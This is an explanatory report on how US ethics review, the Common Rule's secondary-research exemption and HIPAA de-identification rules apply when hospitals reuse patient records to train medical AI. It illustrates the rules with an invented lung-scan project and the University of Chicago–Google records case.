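# Research ethics review and the reuse of existing records to build AI

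## How research ethics review works and when it applies

In research ethics review, a committee checks a study of people before it begins and can approve it, demand changes or refuse it. The committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in Britain; "ethics board" here means either. Governments built the system around people who take part in studies, for example by swallowing a trial drug or answering a questionnaire.

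Hospitals, companies and universities build much of medical AI by training models on records that someone made for another purpose, such as a doctor's notes, a scan, a photograph or a message. This is called secondary use. A large share of it never reaches an ethics board, mostly because of how the rules define research and the people in it.

Suppose a US hospital has ten years of chest scans, each with a radiologist's written report. The hospital wants to train a model to spot signs of lung cancer and, if it works, use it on new patients. Nobody will call the old patients back in, and most will never hear of the project. The plan is ordinary. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lists a system for detecting cancer in CT or MRI scans as an example of AI research in its guidance *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, which uses the federal government's new term for AI.

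### Why ethics boards exist and what they weigh

Ethics boards developed in response to abusive research. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 set standards for judging doctors and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In 1964 the World Medical Association issued the Declaration of Helsinki, its principles for medical research, and in 1975 it added that an independent committee should consider each study plan. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee study tracked untreated syphilis in poor, rural black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available, to avoid interrupting the project. The press exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a commission to identify the principles that research on people should follow.

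The commission's Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*, names three ethical principles. Respect for persons leads to informed consent, which means people should know what a study involves and choose freely whether to join. Beneficence leads to weighing risks against benefits. Justice leads to fair selection of participants, so that researchers do not keep drawing on the poor, the very sick or the institutionalised because they are easy to reach.

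Sixteen federal agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, in 1991, according to the University of North Carolina's guide *Final (Revised) Common Rule*. The current text, in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires a review board of at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. To approve a study, the board must find that the risks are minimised and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair and that privacy protections are adequate. It must also ensure that researchers obtain informed consent, unless it waives that requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* (2018) gives the main conditions for a waiver: the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not adversely affect people's rights and welfare, and the research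 would be impracticable without it. A hospital that would otherwise have to trace ten years of former patients would have a strong case for a waiver, so even after a full review, a board might approve the study without anyone asking those patients for consent.

Under the Common Rule, boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among its risks. The Belmont Report was broader and recognised that research can harm or benefit society at large and special groups within it. The exclusion matters a great deal for AI because a model can harm a group of people who were not research subjects. If the hospital's model misses more cancers in women than in men, for example, the women it fails later may have had no scan in the training data. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, wrote in *IRB Considerations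 on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that most boards would read the rule as barring them from protecting against such harm. Yet boards may count the benefits to future patients, a difference in treatment that the committee reasonably called asymmetric.

### Four questions that decide whether a project reaches a board

A board considers these matters only if the project falls within its remit. That depends on whether the work is research, whether it involves a human subject, whether it is exempt, and whether the rule covers the organisation.

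The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Treating a patient is not research, and a hospital's effort to improve its own service usually isn't either. However, *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for review boards from the clinical trials policy centre MRCT Center and the review company WCG, cautions that a plan to apply the lessons more widely may make such an effort research. The rule also excludes journalism and similar scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal justice work and national security operations.

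Training a model does not clearly count as research, because collecting data purely to train or check an algorithm arguably does not aim at general knowledge. SACHRP accepted this argument for an algorithm that will only ever run on its original dataset, but not for a tool meant for other people or for data not yet collected. It compared such a tool to a new laboratory test and thought it should have the same oversight. By that standard, the hospital is doing research. But SACHRP only advises, and a hospital that classes the work as local quality improvement may never apply to a board.

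A human subject is a living person whom a researcher interacts with, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Some patients in the archive will have died, so they are not human subjects. The other patients' scans are clearly private, since the regulation gives medical records as an example of private information. Whether those patients are human subjects therefore depends on whether their scans are identifiable, meaning that the researcher knows or "may readily" ascertain whose they are. If the names and numbers are removed before the researcher sees the scans, the project may count as "not human subjects research" and fall entirely outside the Common Rule.

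SACHRP also considered whether people whose faces are collected from websites to study faces in general might not count as subjects, because the pictures are not "about" them. The committee noted that the same argument would apply to blood samples that a laboratory gathers to establish normal ranges, where the donors do count as subjects. It concluded that the drafters had not intended the word "about" to create such a test.

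Exempt research is legally distinct from research found to be "not human subjects research", though the practical result can look the same. Exempt research does involve human subjects, but the Common Rule frees it from most requirements, including full board review. One exemption covers much secondary use of records, and a project can qualify for it even if its source records include names.

Coverage also depends on the organisation, because the Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. If the hospital pays for the project itself, or a company obtains the scans and trains the model with investors' money, the rule may not apply. During the last revision, regulators proposed covering clinical trials without federal funding, but UNC lists this among the proposals they dropped. The change would have made little difference here,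 because the rule defines a clinical trial as research that assigns people to an intervention, and training a model on old scans does not do that.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has its own rules on human subjects, and these generally apply regardless of who funds the research. They may also require review of research on de-identified data. NIH tells its researchers that FDA regulations do not distinguish identifiable from de-identified data, so a project using machine learning to find people who might develop a disease needs board review even at the training stage. The MRCT Center's decision tree starts instead from the Common Rule's definitions. If a project has no human participants under those definitions, the tree advises that review is not generally required, and the FDA questions come in later sections. Two conscientious hospitals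 could plausibly reach different conclusions about whether using the same de-identified scans requires review.

### One hospital record in four forms

Since so much depends on identifiability, it helps to see what happens to a single record. Ellen Marsh is an invented patient.

| Form | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|
| Identifiable | Ellen Marsh, hospital number 4471902, born 14 March 1951, Dayton, Ohio. Chest scan on 9 October 2019: 3 cm mass in the right lung |
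| Pseudonymised | Patient P-20931, female, born 1951, Ohio. Chest scan on 9 October 2019: 3 cm mass in the right lung |
| De-identified (US list of identifiers) | Female, born 1951, Ohio. Chest scan in 2019: 3 cm mass in the right lung |
| Anonymous | In 2019, 31 of 2,140 chest scans of women in their sixties showed a mass |

In the pseudonymised version, a code replaces the name and number, and the hospital keeps a key that links the code to them. Developers can use the code to tell that a scan from 2016 and another from 2019 belong to the same woman, which lets a model learn how a tumour changes. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires the holder to keep the key separately and securely, and treats the coded data as personal data for anyone who has the key.

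De-identified data have had more information removed. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two methods under HIPAA, the US health privacy law: removing a fixed list of identifiers or having an expert assess the risk. Under the list method, a patient's initials count as identifying, as does any date more precise than a year, including test dates, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information* (2012). This is why the table gives only the year, "2019".

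*ICO publishes anonymisation guidance* (2025), a report from SCL, a British technology law society, explains that data protection law does not cover anonymous data, which cannot reasonably be traced to anyone. A count like the one in the table meets that standard fairly easily, but it is useless for training an image model, which needs the individual scans. It is much harder to determine whether a collection of individual scans can ever be anonymous, and developers have an obvious interest in concluding that it can.

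Institutions use different terms for coded data. The MRCT Center calls data "de-identified" when a code linking it to the person exists but the investigator cannot access it, while the ICO calls replacing a name with a reference number pseudonymisation. The legal treatment differs too. In an example from UNC, fingerprints are not identifiable under the Common Rule when the researcher holding them lacks the code linking them to names. The same coded file can therefore be personal data for a British hospital that holds the key but involve no human subject for an American researcher who does not.

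These labels don't determine whether someone could work out whose record it is. Re-identification usually relies on a second source. For example, the Congressional Research Service notes that a person can match supposedly de-identified genomic data against identifiable information in other public databases. The revised Common Rule required federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and at least every four years after that; in October 2022 SACHRP called the re-examination overdue. The MRCT Center suggests that boards also consider whether data are "linkable" to a person, which seems to address the risk of re-identification more directly.

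### From old scans to a working model

The hospital's project has four steps: collection, training, validation and deployment.

The hospital scanned these patients years ago to treat them, so no ethics board had a reason to review the scans' collection. The hospital now copies the scans from its archive, removes or replaces identifiers, and may add data from elsewhere. At this point, a board can examine the terms on which the hospital first obtained the records, whether consent or a waiver covers the new use, and whether combining datasets makes patients easier to identify. This is also the best time to exclude a patient's data, because there can be limits on removing it from a model later. The University of Washington's guidance for its medical researchers is that consent forms should describe these limits.

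Training a model means repeatedly correcting its estimates. The model takes in a scan and estimates the chance that it shows cancer. At first the estimates are close to random. Software compares each one with the answer in the radiologist's report and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings, of which there may be millions, so that the next estimate is closer. After many passes through the archive, the settings capture patterns that distinguish scans with cancer from scans without. If the radiologists tended to miss a type of tumour, the model can learn to miss it too.

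Validation tests the trained model on scans that were not used to train it. Say the hospital held back 10,000 scans, 100 of them showing cancer. The model flags 90 of those 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 healthy scans. Although the false alarm rate is only 5 per cent, fewer than one in six of the flagged patients has cancer. Staff can then break the figures down by sex, age, ethnicity or scanner, because a model may do well overall and badly for one group. They will not detect this if the old records contain few people from that group.

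Training and validation both happen on a computer, away from patients, and review tends to be light where it happens at all. The University of Washington splits development into discovery, translation and deployment. Its board now covers some work on de-identified data that it previously didn't review. The first two stages, which roughly match training and validation, usually qualify for expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member can approve the study without a board meeting, but only the full board can refuse it. Each new stage needs a new application or an amendment. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose a similar model in which oversight depends on a project's maturity and its potential effect on people.

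Deployment is the step most likely to hurt someone, and the word has two meanings. The MRCT Center and the University of Washington use it to mean applying a tested model to people within a study. Such a study has participants in the traditional sense, and the full board will often review it. In ordinary speech, and for the hospital, deployment means using the model for every chest patient who comes in. That use is care, which the Belmont Report classes as practice rather than research.

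The FDA may still regulate the hospital's model as a medical device. NIH notes that software for analysing medical images cannot use the exclusion from device rules that covers some clinical decision tools. But device regulation concerns whether a product is safe and does what its maker claims. Whether the hospital should have asked Ellen Marsh before it used her scan is a question for an ethics board. If the hospital trains the model on de-identified records and moves it straight from testing on held-back scans to clinical use, a board may never consider that question.

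## The United States exemption for research on existing records

Suppose the hospital with ten years of chest scans wins a federal grant for its lung cancer project, so that the Common Rule applies. On SACHRP's reading, the work is research, and the living patients are human subjects as long as their scans are identifiable. Even so, the project usually doesn't need to go to an ethics board, because section 46.104(d)(4) of the Common Rule exempts "secondary research for which consent is not required".

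### The four parts of the exemption

A project qualifies for the exemption if it meets any one of four conditions in the eCFR text. None of the conditions requires a board to review the project first or limits the number of records, so the exemption can cover both a student reading fifty charts and a consortium training a model on fifty million.

The exemption lets a researcher use named scans or photographs without consent if they are already publicly available. The text does not mention whether the people shown agreed to publication. This is hard to reconcile with the rule's definition of private information, which includes details that a person gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view. SACHRP raised the problem in an earlier version of its AI opinion, from July 2022, which HHS also publishes. It found the language ambiguous when "so-called private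 information is deemed publicly available".

Researchers who open Ellen Marsh's named record can also qualify if their notes do not readily reveal her identity, either directly or through a linked code, and they do not contact or re-identify her. Notes such as "female, born 1951, 3 cm mass in the right lung" would qualify, but notes under the code P-20931 would not if the researchers also held the key. The condition against re-identification binds the investigator but does not mention anyone who later receives the dataset or a model trained on it.

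One part of the exemption lets hospitals keep patients' names in the records they study. It covers a researcher's use of identifiable health information where HIPAA, the health privacy law, already regulates that use as research, public health activity or "health care operations". The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that the aim is to avoid regulating the same study twice. HIPAA generally requires the patient's authorisation for research unless a review board or a similar privacy board waives it, so a committee may still review the project, but under privacy law. A company outside HIPAA could not use this part of the exemption for named scans it got from the hospital, though it might not need an exemption if it had no federal money.

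The remaining part of the exemption covers research by or for a federal agency on information that the government collected for some other reason, provided that any identifiable information is kept in systems covered by federal privacy statutes. A team at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, might rely on it to train a model on veterans' scans.

All four parts of the exemption cover research on children's records. Research on prisoners' records is exempt only if it aims at a broader population and includes prisoners incidentally, so research on an archive of chest scans that contains some prisoners' scans could qualify.

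### Broad consent, the exemption that involves asking

Before 2017, a researcher whose old consent forms did not cover a new study had to find the participants again, obtain a waiver or strip out the identifiers. The revised rule added the option of broad consent, in which a person agrees in advance to the storage and later research use of identifiable records without knowing which studies will use them. The form must describe in general terms the types of research, the information involved, whether the holder might share it, and the kinds of institutions and researchers that might use it.

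One exemption then covers storing the records and another covers the later research. Both require a "limited" review, in which the board checks a few specified points. For storage, it confirms that researchers obtained and documented the consent properly. For a later study, it confirms that the work falls within what people agreed to and that privacy protections are adequate. The study plan cannot include giving participants their individual results.

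Oddly, a hospital that asked its patients for broad consent has to go to a board, while one that asked nobody can often use section 46.104(d)(4) and skip the board. Broad consent therefore offers little for routine scans, and it comes too late for an archive whose patients never saw a form. Regulators also dropped a plan for a standard broad consent template, according to UNC, which left institutions to write their own.

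In *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, Defino (2025) interviewed Molly Klote, who ran HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) for six months in 2025. Klote suspected that limited review did not work, but said she had no data and so had not tried to change it.

According to the Congressional Research Service, ordinary research consent forms must now also state either that researchers may use de-identified material in future studies without asking again, or that they will never do so. Ellen Marsh went to hospital for treatment and signed no research consent form, so she would not have received this notice.

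### Work that never enters the rule

The exemption matters only for projects covered by the Common Rule. An institution that does federally funded research gives the government a written assurance that it will comply, but a company funded only by investors does not have to. Under the eCFR text, agency heads can extend the rule to other research activities, but only those that an agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates.

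A developer may also argue that it is building a product and does not mean to contribute to general knowledge. It may never publish anything. As the previous section described, SACHRP rejected this argument for tools meant for wider use. The committee added that passage between the July 2022 version of its opinion and the one approved that October, evidently because it thought the point needed settling.

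The regulation partly supports SACHRP's position. Its definition of research includes testing and evaluation, and an activity that meets the definition is research even if it belongs to a programme with another name. Some "demonstration and service programs" may also include research activities. So the hospital's choice to call its lung project quality improvement does not determine whether the project is legally research, even if no board ever checks it.

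### When FDA rules apply

Whether FDA rules apply depends more on the product than on who funds the research. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. According to NIH, an AI tool that is the subject of a study may be an investigational device, in which case the study must follow FDA regulations and go through a review board. NIH distinguishes such studies from research that uses an existing tool, for example to extract data from medical records, without testing whether the tool is safe or effective.

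Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device: programs for billing and scheduling, electronic patient records, and wellness apps that make no claims about disease. Software that advises clinicians is also excluded if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices, it must work with medical information, it must support a professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its advice independently. A model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment is probably outside the device rules. The lung model analyses scans, so it fails the first condition.

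NIH reads the FDA rules broadly. It tells researchers that the regulations "treat the data itself as a human subject", as they do biological specimens. On that reading, a study can be exempt under the Common Rule and still need review by an ethics board. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress told HHS to reconcile the two sets of rules as far as possible, and the FDA proposed a rule to do so in September 2022. The FDA had not finalised the rule by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

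### Four routes for the same project

The hospital can now take its lung model down any of four routes. The table assumes federal funding and leaves the FDA aside.

| Route | Position under the Common Rule | What a board sees |
|---|---|---|
| The team downloads chest scans from a public collection | Exempt, because the scans are publicly available | Nothing, unless the hospital's own policy requires a request to confirm the exemption |
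| Hospital staff remove identifiers and then give the scans to the team | Probably not human subjects research | At most a short request to confirm this, with no study to approve |
| The team uses named scans inside the hospital | Exempt, because HIPAA governs the use | Possibly a request to waive patients' authorisation under HIPAA, unless a privacy board handles it |
| The hospital registers the work as quality improvement | Not research, if the label is correct | Nothing |

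Whichever route the project takes, the Common Rule does not require a board to ask whether the archive contains enough women or whether patients would object to a company selling the finished model. But if the team follows NIH's reading of the FDA rules, a board could review the project on any route that involves research, including the de-identified one.

### Who decides which route applies

The exemption does not name anyone who must confirm that a project qualifies. Klote, who used to work on research oversight at the VA, told Defino that it was a "huge administrative headache" to decide whether a project is research, whether it meets an exemption and whether it needs limited review. The VA used to make some of these decisions from checklists. In other cases, Klote recalled, someone would read the plan and say, "Oh, I think it looks exempt."

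The VA replaced this with an online tool that uses branching questions to send each project to the right office. Projects that are not research now go to quality management staff instead of the research office. This is a real attempt to fill the gap, since someone at least knows the work is happening, but that is much less than weighing consent or privacy.

Klote was adapting the tool for studies that HHS funds, and the work stopped when she lost her job. "I was the branching logic," she told Defino. According to UNC, regulators had abandoned an earlier plan for an online exemption tool when they last revised the rule.

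Without a shared tool, boards can give similar projects different answers, especially because NIH and the MRCT Center give them different starting points for de-identified data. But Klote's account is one official's recollection and does not show how often boards disagree.

### SACHRP's verdict in 2022

SACHRP concluded in October 2022 that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses. Exemptions trade some individual control for the common good of new knowledge, and the committee considered this approach "not necessarily wrong". But it objected that regulators had designed the exemptions before AI and very large datasets were common, and that AI researchers were now taking advantage of them for a purpose nobody had planned.

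Part of the problem is that patients who want hospital care cannot decline to contribute data, because a hospital makes a record of everyone it treats. People choose to post on social media, but SACHRP thought some might not have posted had they known about the other uses of their posts. The committee asked the health secretary to consider a more careful definition of public and private, since people now have to share a good deal of once-private information to take part in ordinary life.

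The opinion's strongest criticism concerns identifiability. The rule depends on whether a researcher can readily work out who someone is, which SACHRP thought made sense when researchers analysed each dataset alone. For example, a de-identified row for Ellen Marsh might list a woman born in 1951, living in Ohio, with a 3 cm mass in her right lung in 2019. If her daughter once ran an online appeal that gave her mother's age, her state, and the size and year of the tumour, anyone with both the row and the appeal could make a good guess at the match. SACHRP noted that some technologies offer much stronger protection, but they are complex, poorly understood and often make the data less useful. It expected few researchers to adopt them unless regulators required them to.

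According to the Congressional Research Service, the Common Rule does not treat a genome sequence as readily identifiable if no name or address is attached. SACHRP, however, called genomic data "arguably intrinsically identifying".

A model can infer things that people never disclosed, and the committee also raised the possibility that combining enough data could let researchers recreate someone's private life without learning the person's name. SACHRP called the results "virtual subjects" and asked whether studying them differed meaningfully from studying identifiable people. It urged the secretary to re-examine identifiability, as the rule requires, and to consider whether the concept was still a useful boundary.

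SACHRP's other main concern was group harm. The people who train a model often did not assemble its dataset, so they may not know whom the data leave out. SACHRP cited genomic research at Arizona State University on samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe as evidence that a group can have its own interests in biomedical research. Tribes are sovereign and can adapt the Common Rule for their communities, which most other groups cannot do.

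SACHRP recommended holding forums to hear from affected groups, then issuing formal guidance so that HHS would weigh benefits and harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. Unlike a review board, a funder is not restricted in considering long-range effects. The committee doubted that boards could solve the problem themselves. It wrote that they have little "wiggle room" in deciding whether the rule applies, and that leaving the matter to each institution would protect some people better than others.

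### The case for the exemption

The exemption has a serious defence, and some of the best support for it comes from SACHRP. The committee expected that the few AI studies that do need review would usually count as minimal risk, meaning no more risk than people meet in daily life or a routine examination. They would qualify for expedited review and very likely for a waiver of consent. Nobody gives Ellen Marsh a drug or asks her to come back. If ordinary review would nearly always approve these studies without consent, it is fair to ask what the hospital and its board would gain from the paperwork.

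Review also takes time that a board could spend on riskier studies. HHS makes this argument in its current plans to revise the rule. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plans, quotes the department's aim to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities". A board that has to examine every archive project will have less time for studies in which a careless decision can kill someone, such as a trial of a new chemotherapy drug.

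Asking for consent can also make a dataset less representative. Suppose an archive holds records of 100,000 patients, of whom 10,000 speak little English, and 1 per cent of each group has cancer. The hospital writes to all of them for consent. If 80 per cent of the fluent speakers agree and 40 per cent of the others do, the smaller group falls from 10 per cent of the data to about 5 per cent, and its cancer cases fall from 100 to 40. If the hospital holds back a tenth of the data for testing, it has four cancer cases with which to judge whether the model works for these patients. A consent requirement could therefore worsen the harm to groups that SACHRP was worried about.

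This last argument is a strong reason not to require consent from every patient, but a review board can achieve that by granting a waiver. The exemption removes the need for review as well as consent, and only the arguments about low risk and wasted effort are relevant to removing review.

The argument that this research is low-risk depends on whether one counts the risk to each patient or the total expected harm. If the chance of someone re-identifying any one patient and causing harm is 1 in 100,000, a study of fifty charts is almost certain to hurt nobody. At the same odds, a study of ten million records would be expected to harm 100 people. The risk to each patient is the same, and the exemption treats the two projects alike. The risk to each patient also leaves out the harm to future patients whom the model serves badly.

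The claim that review would add little is largely correct under the present rules. SACHRP thought the main protections would come from the board's duties to check privacy and the fair selection of subjects. Those protections are modest, but the checks might prompt someone to ask who can copy the scans and which patients are missing. A short check of large projects would take far less work than full review, although Klote's doubts about limited review suggest that it can also become a formality.

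The defence of the exemption is most convincing for named records inside a hospital, because HIPAA still applies and a committee may have to approve a waiver. It is weaker for notes stripped of identifiers, where protection depends on the researcher's promise not to look people up. It is weakest for public data, because the exemption requires only that the data be publicly available. A person whose photograph somebody else posted therefore has no more protection than one who posted it willingly.

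### What HHS has done since

HHS has addressed one small part of the problem. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) bars researchers from sharing generative AI models trained on human genomic data from the agency's controlled-access repositories, and reminds them not to enter such data into public AI tools. Unlike the Common Rule exemption, the ban treats a trained model as needing protection in its own right. But NIH imposes it through the terms on which it releases data, without a role for an ethics board, and the ban does not cover the hospital's chest scans.

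There is little to report on the wider recommendations. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed two open issues: identifiability, and whether the Common Rule protects people well enough when researchers use their identifiable information to develop AI.

HHS terminated SACHRP, the committee that raised these issues, on 31 March 2025. The department disbanded 77 advisory boards that year, compared with two in the 2024 fiscal year, according to a *Nature* analysis in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

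OHRP, which enforces the Common Rule for HHS and oversees the boards, has shrunk as well. The consumer group Public Citizen says it had about 10 staff after the cuts of spring 2025, compared with about 40 at full staffing. Klote's dismissal took effect that July. Defino reports that she had secured a verbal promise of NIH money to audit research that had drawn no complaints, but the official who made the promise retired and the plan stopped.

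Staff numbers matter because investigations are slow. A news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a US advocacy organisation, says that OHRP investigated a participant's suicide at the New York State Psychiatric Institute and found wider failures in how the institute's board reviewed research. The case became all-consuming for the compliance staff. An office with a quarter of its full staff is unlikely to look for AI projects that hospitals have wrongly labelled exempt, and such projects may cause no visible injury and prompt no complaint.

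The next change to the rule may well widen the exemptions. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* describes a possible revision that would "modernize and simplify" the Common Rule, and gives "expanding exemptions for certain low-risk research activities" as an example. Klote, who is not part of the current leadership, also wanted to deregulate and had considered a new exemption for studies of how hospitals adopt proven treatments.

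Most reuse of records for AI is already exempt or outside the rule. A broader exemption could extend to the rest, mainly identifiable records that are neither public nor covered by HIPAA or the federal Privacy Act, such as those a school or an app might hold. HHS was still working on the proposal in September 2026, according to Gill, and had not published its text.

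## De-identified hospital records shared with companies: the University of Chicago and Google

A US hospital that is not bound by the Common Rule must still comply with HIPAA, the health privacy law, before it gives patients' records to a company. It can do this in several ways without asking the patients. In 2017 the University of Chicago began a research partnership with Google and gave it the records of every adult its hospital had treated over six and a half years. A former patient sued both and lost, although no court ruled that the transfer was proper.

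### Five routes around a patient's permission

HIPAA protects a record only while certain organisations hold it. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (Clayton, Rose and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law applies to identifiable data from "covered entities" and their "business associates". Hospitals, insurers and most doctors are covered entities. A business associate is a contractor that handles records for a covered entity, such as a cloud storage company. A hospital normally needs a patient's written authorisation to give a record to a company for research, but it has five main ways to share records without asking the patient.

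| Route | What the hospital does first | What binds the company afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | Removes 18 kinds of identifier, and has no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone | Nothing in HIPAA |
| Expert Determination | Gets an expert's documented finding that the risk of re-identification is very small | Nothing in HIPAA |
| Limited data set | Removes 16 kinds of direct identifier and signs a data use agreement | The agreement, which forbids re-identification |
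| Waiver of authorisation | Persuades an ethics board or privacy board to approve the research without patients' permission | The written assurances behind the waiver |
| Business associate | Hires the company for a service and signs a contract | HIPAA and the contract |

The Safe Harbor list covers names, places smaller than a state, all dates except the year, telephone and fax numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, and medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers. It also covers vehicle and device numbers, web and IP addresses, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints, full-face photographs and comparable images, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The list applies to patients' relatives too. Software can easily delete a patient's hospital number from a database column, but a line in a doctor's note saying that her daughter Ruth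 drove up from Cincinnati is much harder to catch.

Expert Determination relies on a judgement instead of the list. Someone with statistical expertise must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "very small". Because the risk depends on the recipient, an expert could reasonably approve a file for a small university laboratory but reject it for Google, which may know where many of the same patients have been.

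A limited data set often suits AI developers better, because it can keep exact dates, towns and postcodes. To train a model that predicts who will return to hospital, developers need to know how long patients stayed away. The pseudonymised version of Ellen Marsh's record, with its scan date of 9 October 2019, fails Safe Harbor but could go into a limited data set. The recipient must agree to protect the data, use them only as the agreement allows, report any other use, hold its agents to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients.

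The tests for waiving authorisation resemble the Common Rule's tests for waiving consent, but the risk the board weighs is to privacy. The researchers must have plans to protect and later destroy the identifiers, give written assurances against reuse, and show that they could not practicably do the work without identifiable records.

A company acting as a hospital's business associate can work on fully identified records as long as it is serving the hospital. For example, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues ran children's cancer notes through language models on Amazon's cloud under a contract that barred keeping the text or training on it (*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, 2026). A business associate contract can also let the company de-identify the records for its own purposes.

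Once data count as de-identified, HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer controls them. The hospital can sell them, whereas selling identifiable records usually requires each patient's written authorisation. The buyer can merge them with other databases, train any number of models on them, pass them on and keep them indefinitely. HIPAA does not forbid a buyer outside the health system from re-identifying the patients, so any ban has to come from a contract or another law.

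### What the university gave Google

The University of Chicago and Google wanted models that could predict medical events and help reduce readmissions. Under an agreement of December 2016, the university sent Google the electronic records of everyone aged 18 or over who had used its inpatient, outpatient or emergency services between 1 January 2010 and 30 June 2016. The records included demographics, diagnoses, procedures, medications, laboratory results and vital signs. The fullest public account is the 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Dinerstein v. Google*. The court noted, citing the partners' published study, that Chicago also left in the dates of service and the doctors' free-text notes. The University of California, San Francisco, which supplied records for the same study, included neither.

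The study described the records as de-identified, but exact dates of service rule out Safe Harbor, and the agreement used the term "Limited Data Set". Such confusion is common. *Use and Understanding of Anonymization and De-Identification in the Biomedical Literature* (Chevrier, Foufi and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 60 articles from 2007 to 2017. Of the 38 that used both "anonymisation" and "de-identification" with a clear meaning, half treated them as the same thing. A board that sees "de-identified" on an application therefore can't assume much about what the file contains. Yet the same review reported that boards generally waive consent for data that fit the description.

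The free-text notes were the most contentious part. Matt Dinerstein, the patient who sued, alleged that the university had not redacted them adequately and that nobody had independently checked the process. He pointed out that one of the university's informatics officers had told a Google conference in 2017 that protecting patients in free text requires changing some details, such as age, and deleting others. Under the agreement, Google was to receive patients' ages.

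Little is public about the ethics board's role. The study, published in early 2018, reported that boards approved it "with waiver of informed consent or exemption at each institution". It is unclear from this wording which of the two applied in Chicago. To grant a waiver, the board would have had to weigh the risk to patients, whereas an exemption can require only a check that the project fits a category.

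Patients had also signed an admission form that allowed the hospital to share their information for research that the board had approved and found to pose minimal risk. The form also stated that the research might have commercial value and that patients would receive no compensation, terms that someone who needs hospital care is in a poor position to refuse.

In return for the records, the university received a perpetual licence to use Google's trained models and their predictions for internal, non-commercial research. This licence became the university's biggest legal problem. Google applied for a patent in 2017 on a system that predicts medical events from such records.

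### Why the courts dismissed the case

Dinerstein had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, carrying a phone with Google applications on it. He argued that Google could identify his record by matching its dates to the phone's location history. He did not allege that Google had done so.

HIPAA gives patients no right to sue and leaves enforcement to HHS and state attorneys general, so Dinerstein relied on Illinois law. He accused the university of consumer fraud and of breaking its promises to patients, and Google of inducing it to break them. He also claimed that both had invaded his privacy and unjustly enriched themselves.

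Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the district court dismissed the suit in September 2020, but she concluded that Dinerstein had plausibly alleged a breach of contract. The university had promised to follow federal law and to get written permission before selling patients' information. HIPAA defines a sale as a disclosure in exchange for direct or indirect remuneration, which need not be money. It makes an exception for research only if the hospital receives no more than a reasonable fee to cover its costs. The judge thought that the licence appeared to count as remuneration and was not such a fee.

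The sale rule covers only identifiable information. If the university had removed the dates and everything else on the Safe Harbor list, it could have traded the same patients' records for the same licence without breaking this rule.

On other points the judge sided with the university. She found that, apart from the question of sale, Dinerstein had not alleged facts suggesting that the transfer broke HIPAA's conditions for limited data sets or for research with board approval. Illinois law gives patients a right to be told about research on them and to refuse it, but she read this right as covering only research that involves directly diagnosing or treating people, not research on records of past treatment.

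The contract claim then failed because Dinerstein could not show a financial loss. He argued that part of the price of his care was for privacy, so he had overpaid, but the judge found this theory too indefinite. He also argued that the university owed him a royalty for using his record, which she rejected because he had no recognised property right in his medical information. She dismissed the privacy claim too, and declined to create a new right in Illinois to sue over a breach of medical confidentiality.

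Dinerstein appealed, and in July 2023 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled against him on a different ground. The court changed the judgment to a dismissal for lack of standing and upheld it as changed, according to the docket entry on PacerMonitor, a site that republishes court records. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury. The district judge had called it a "close call" whether a broken contract is enough by itself, and decided that it was. The appeals court disagreed, according to *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC*, a summary by the legal research service Midpage. The court applied Supreme Court rulings that included one from 2021, after the district judge's decision.

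The appeals court also found the risk that Google would later identify patients too speculative, because Google had agreed not to identify them and, as far as the complaint showed, had not tried. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), quotes the judges' conclusion that Dinerstein was challenging "an event that caused him no harm".

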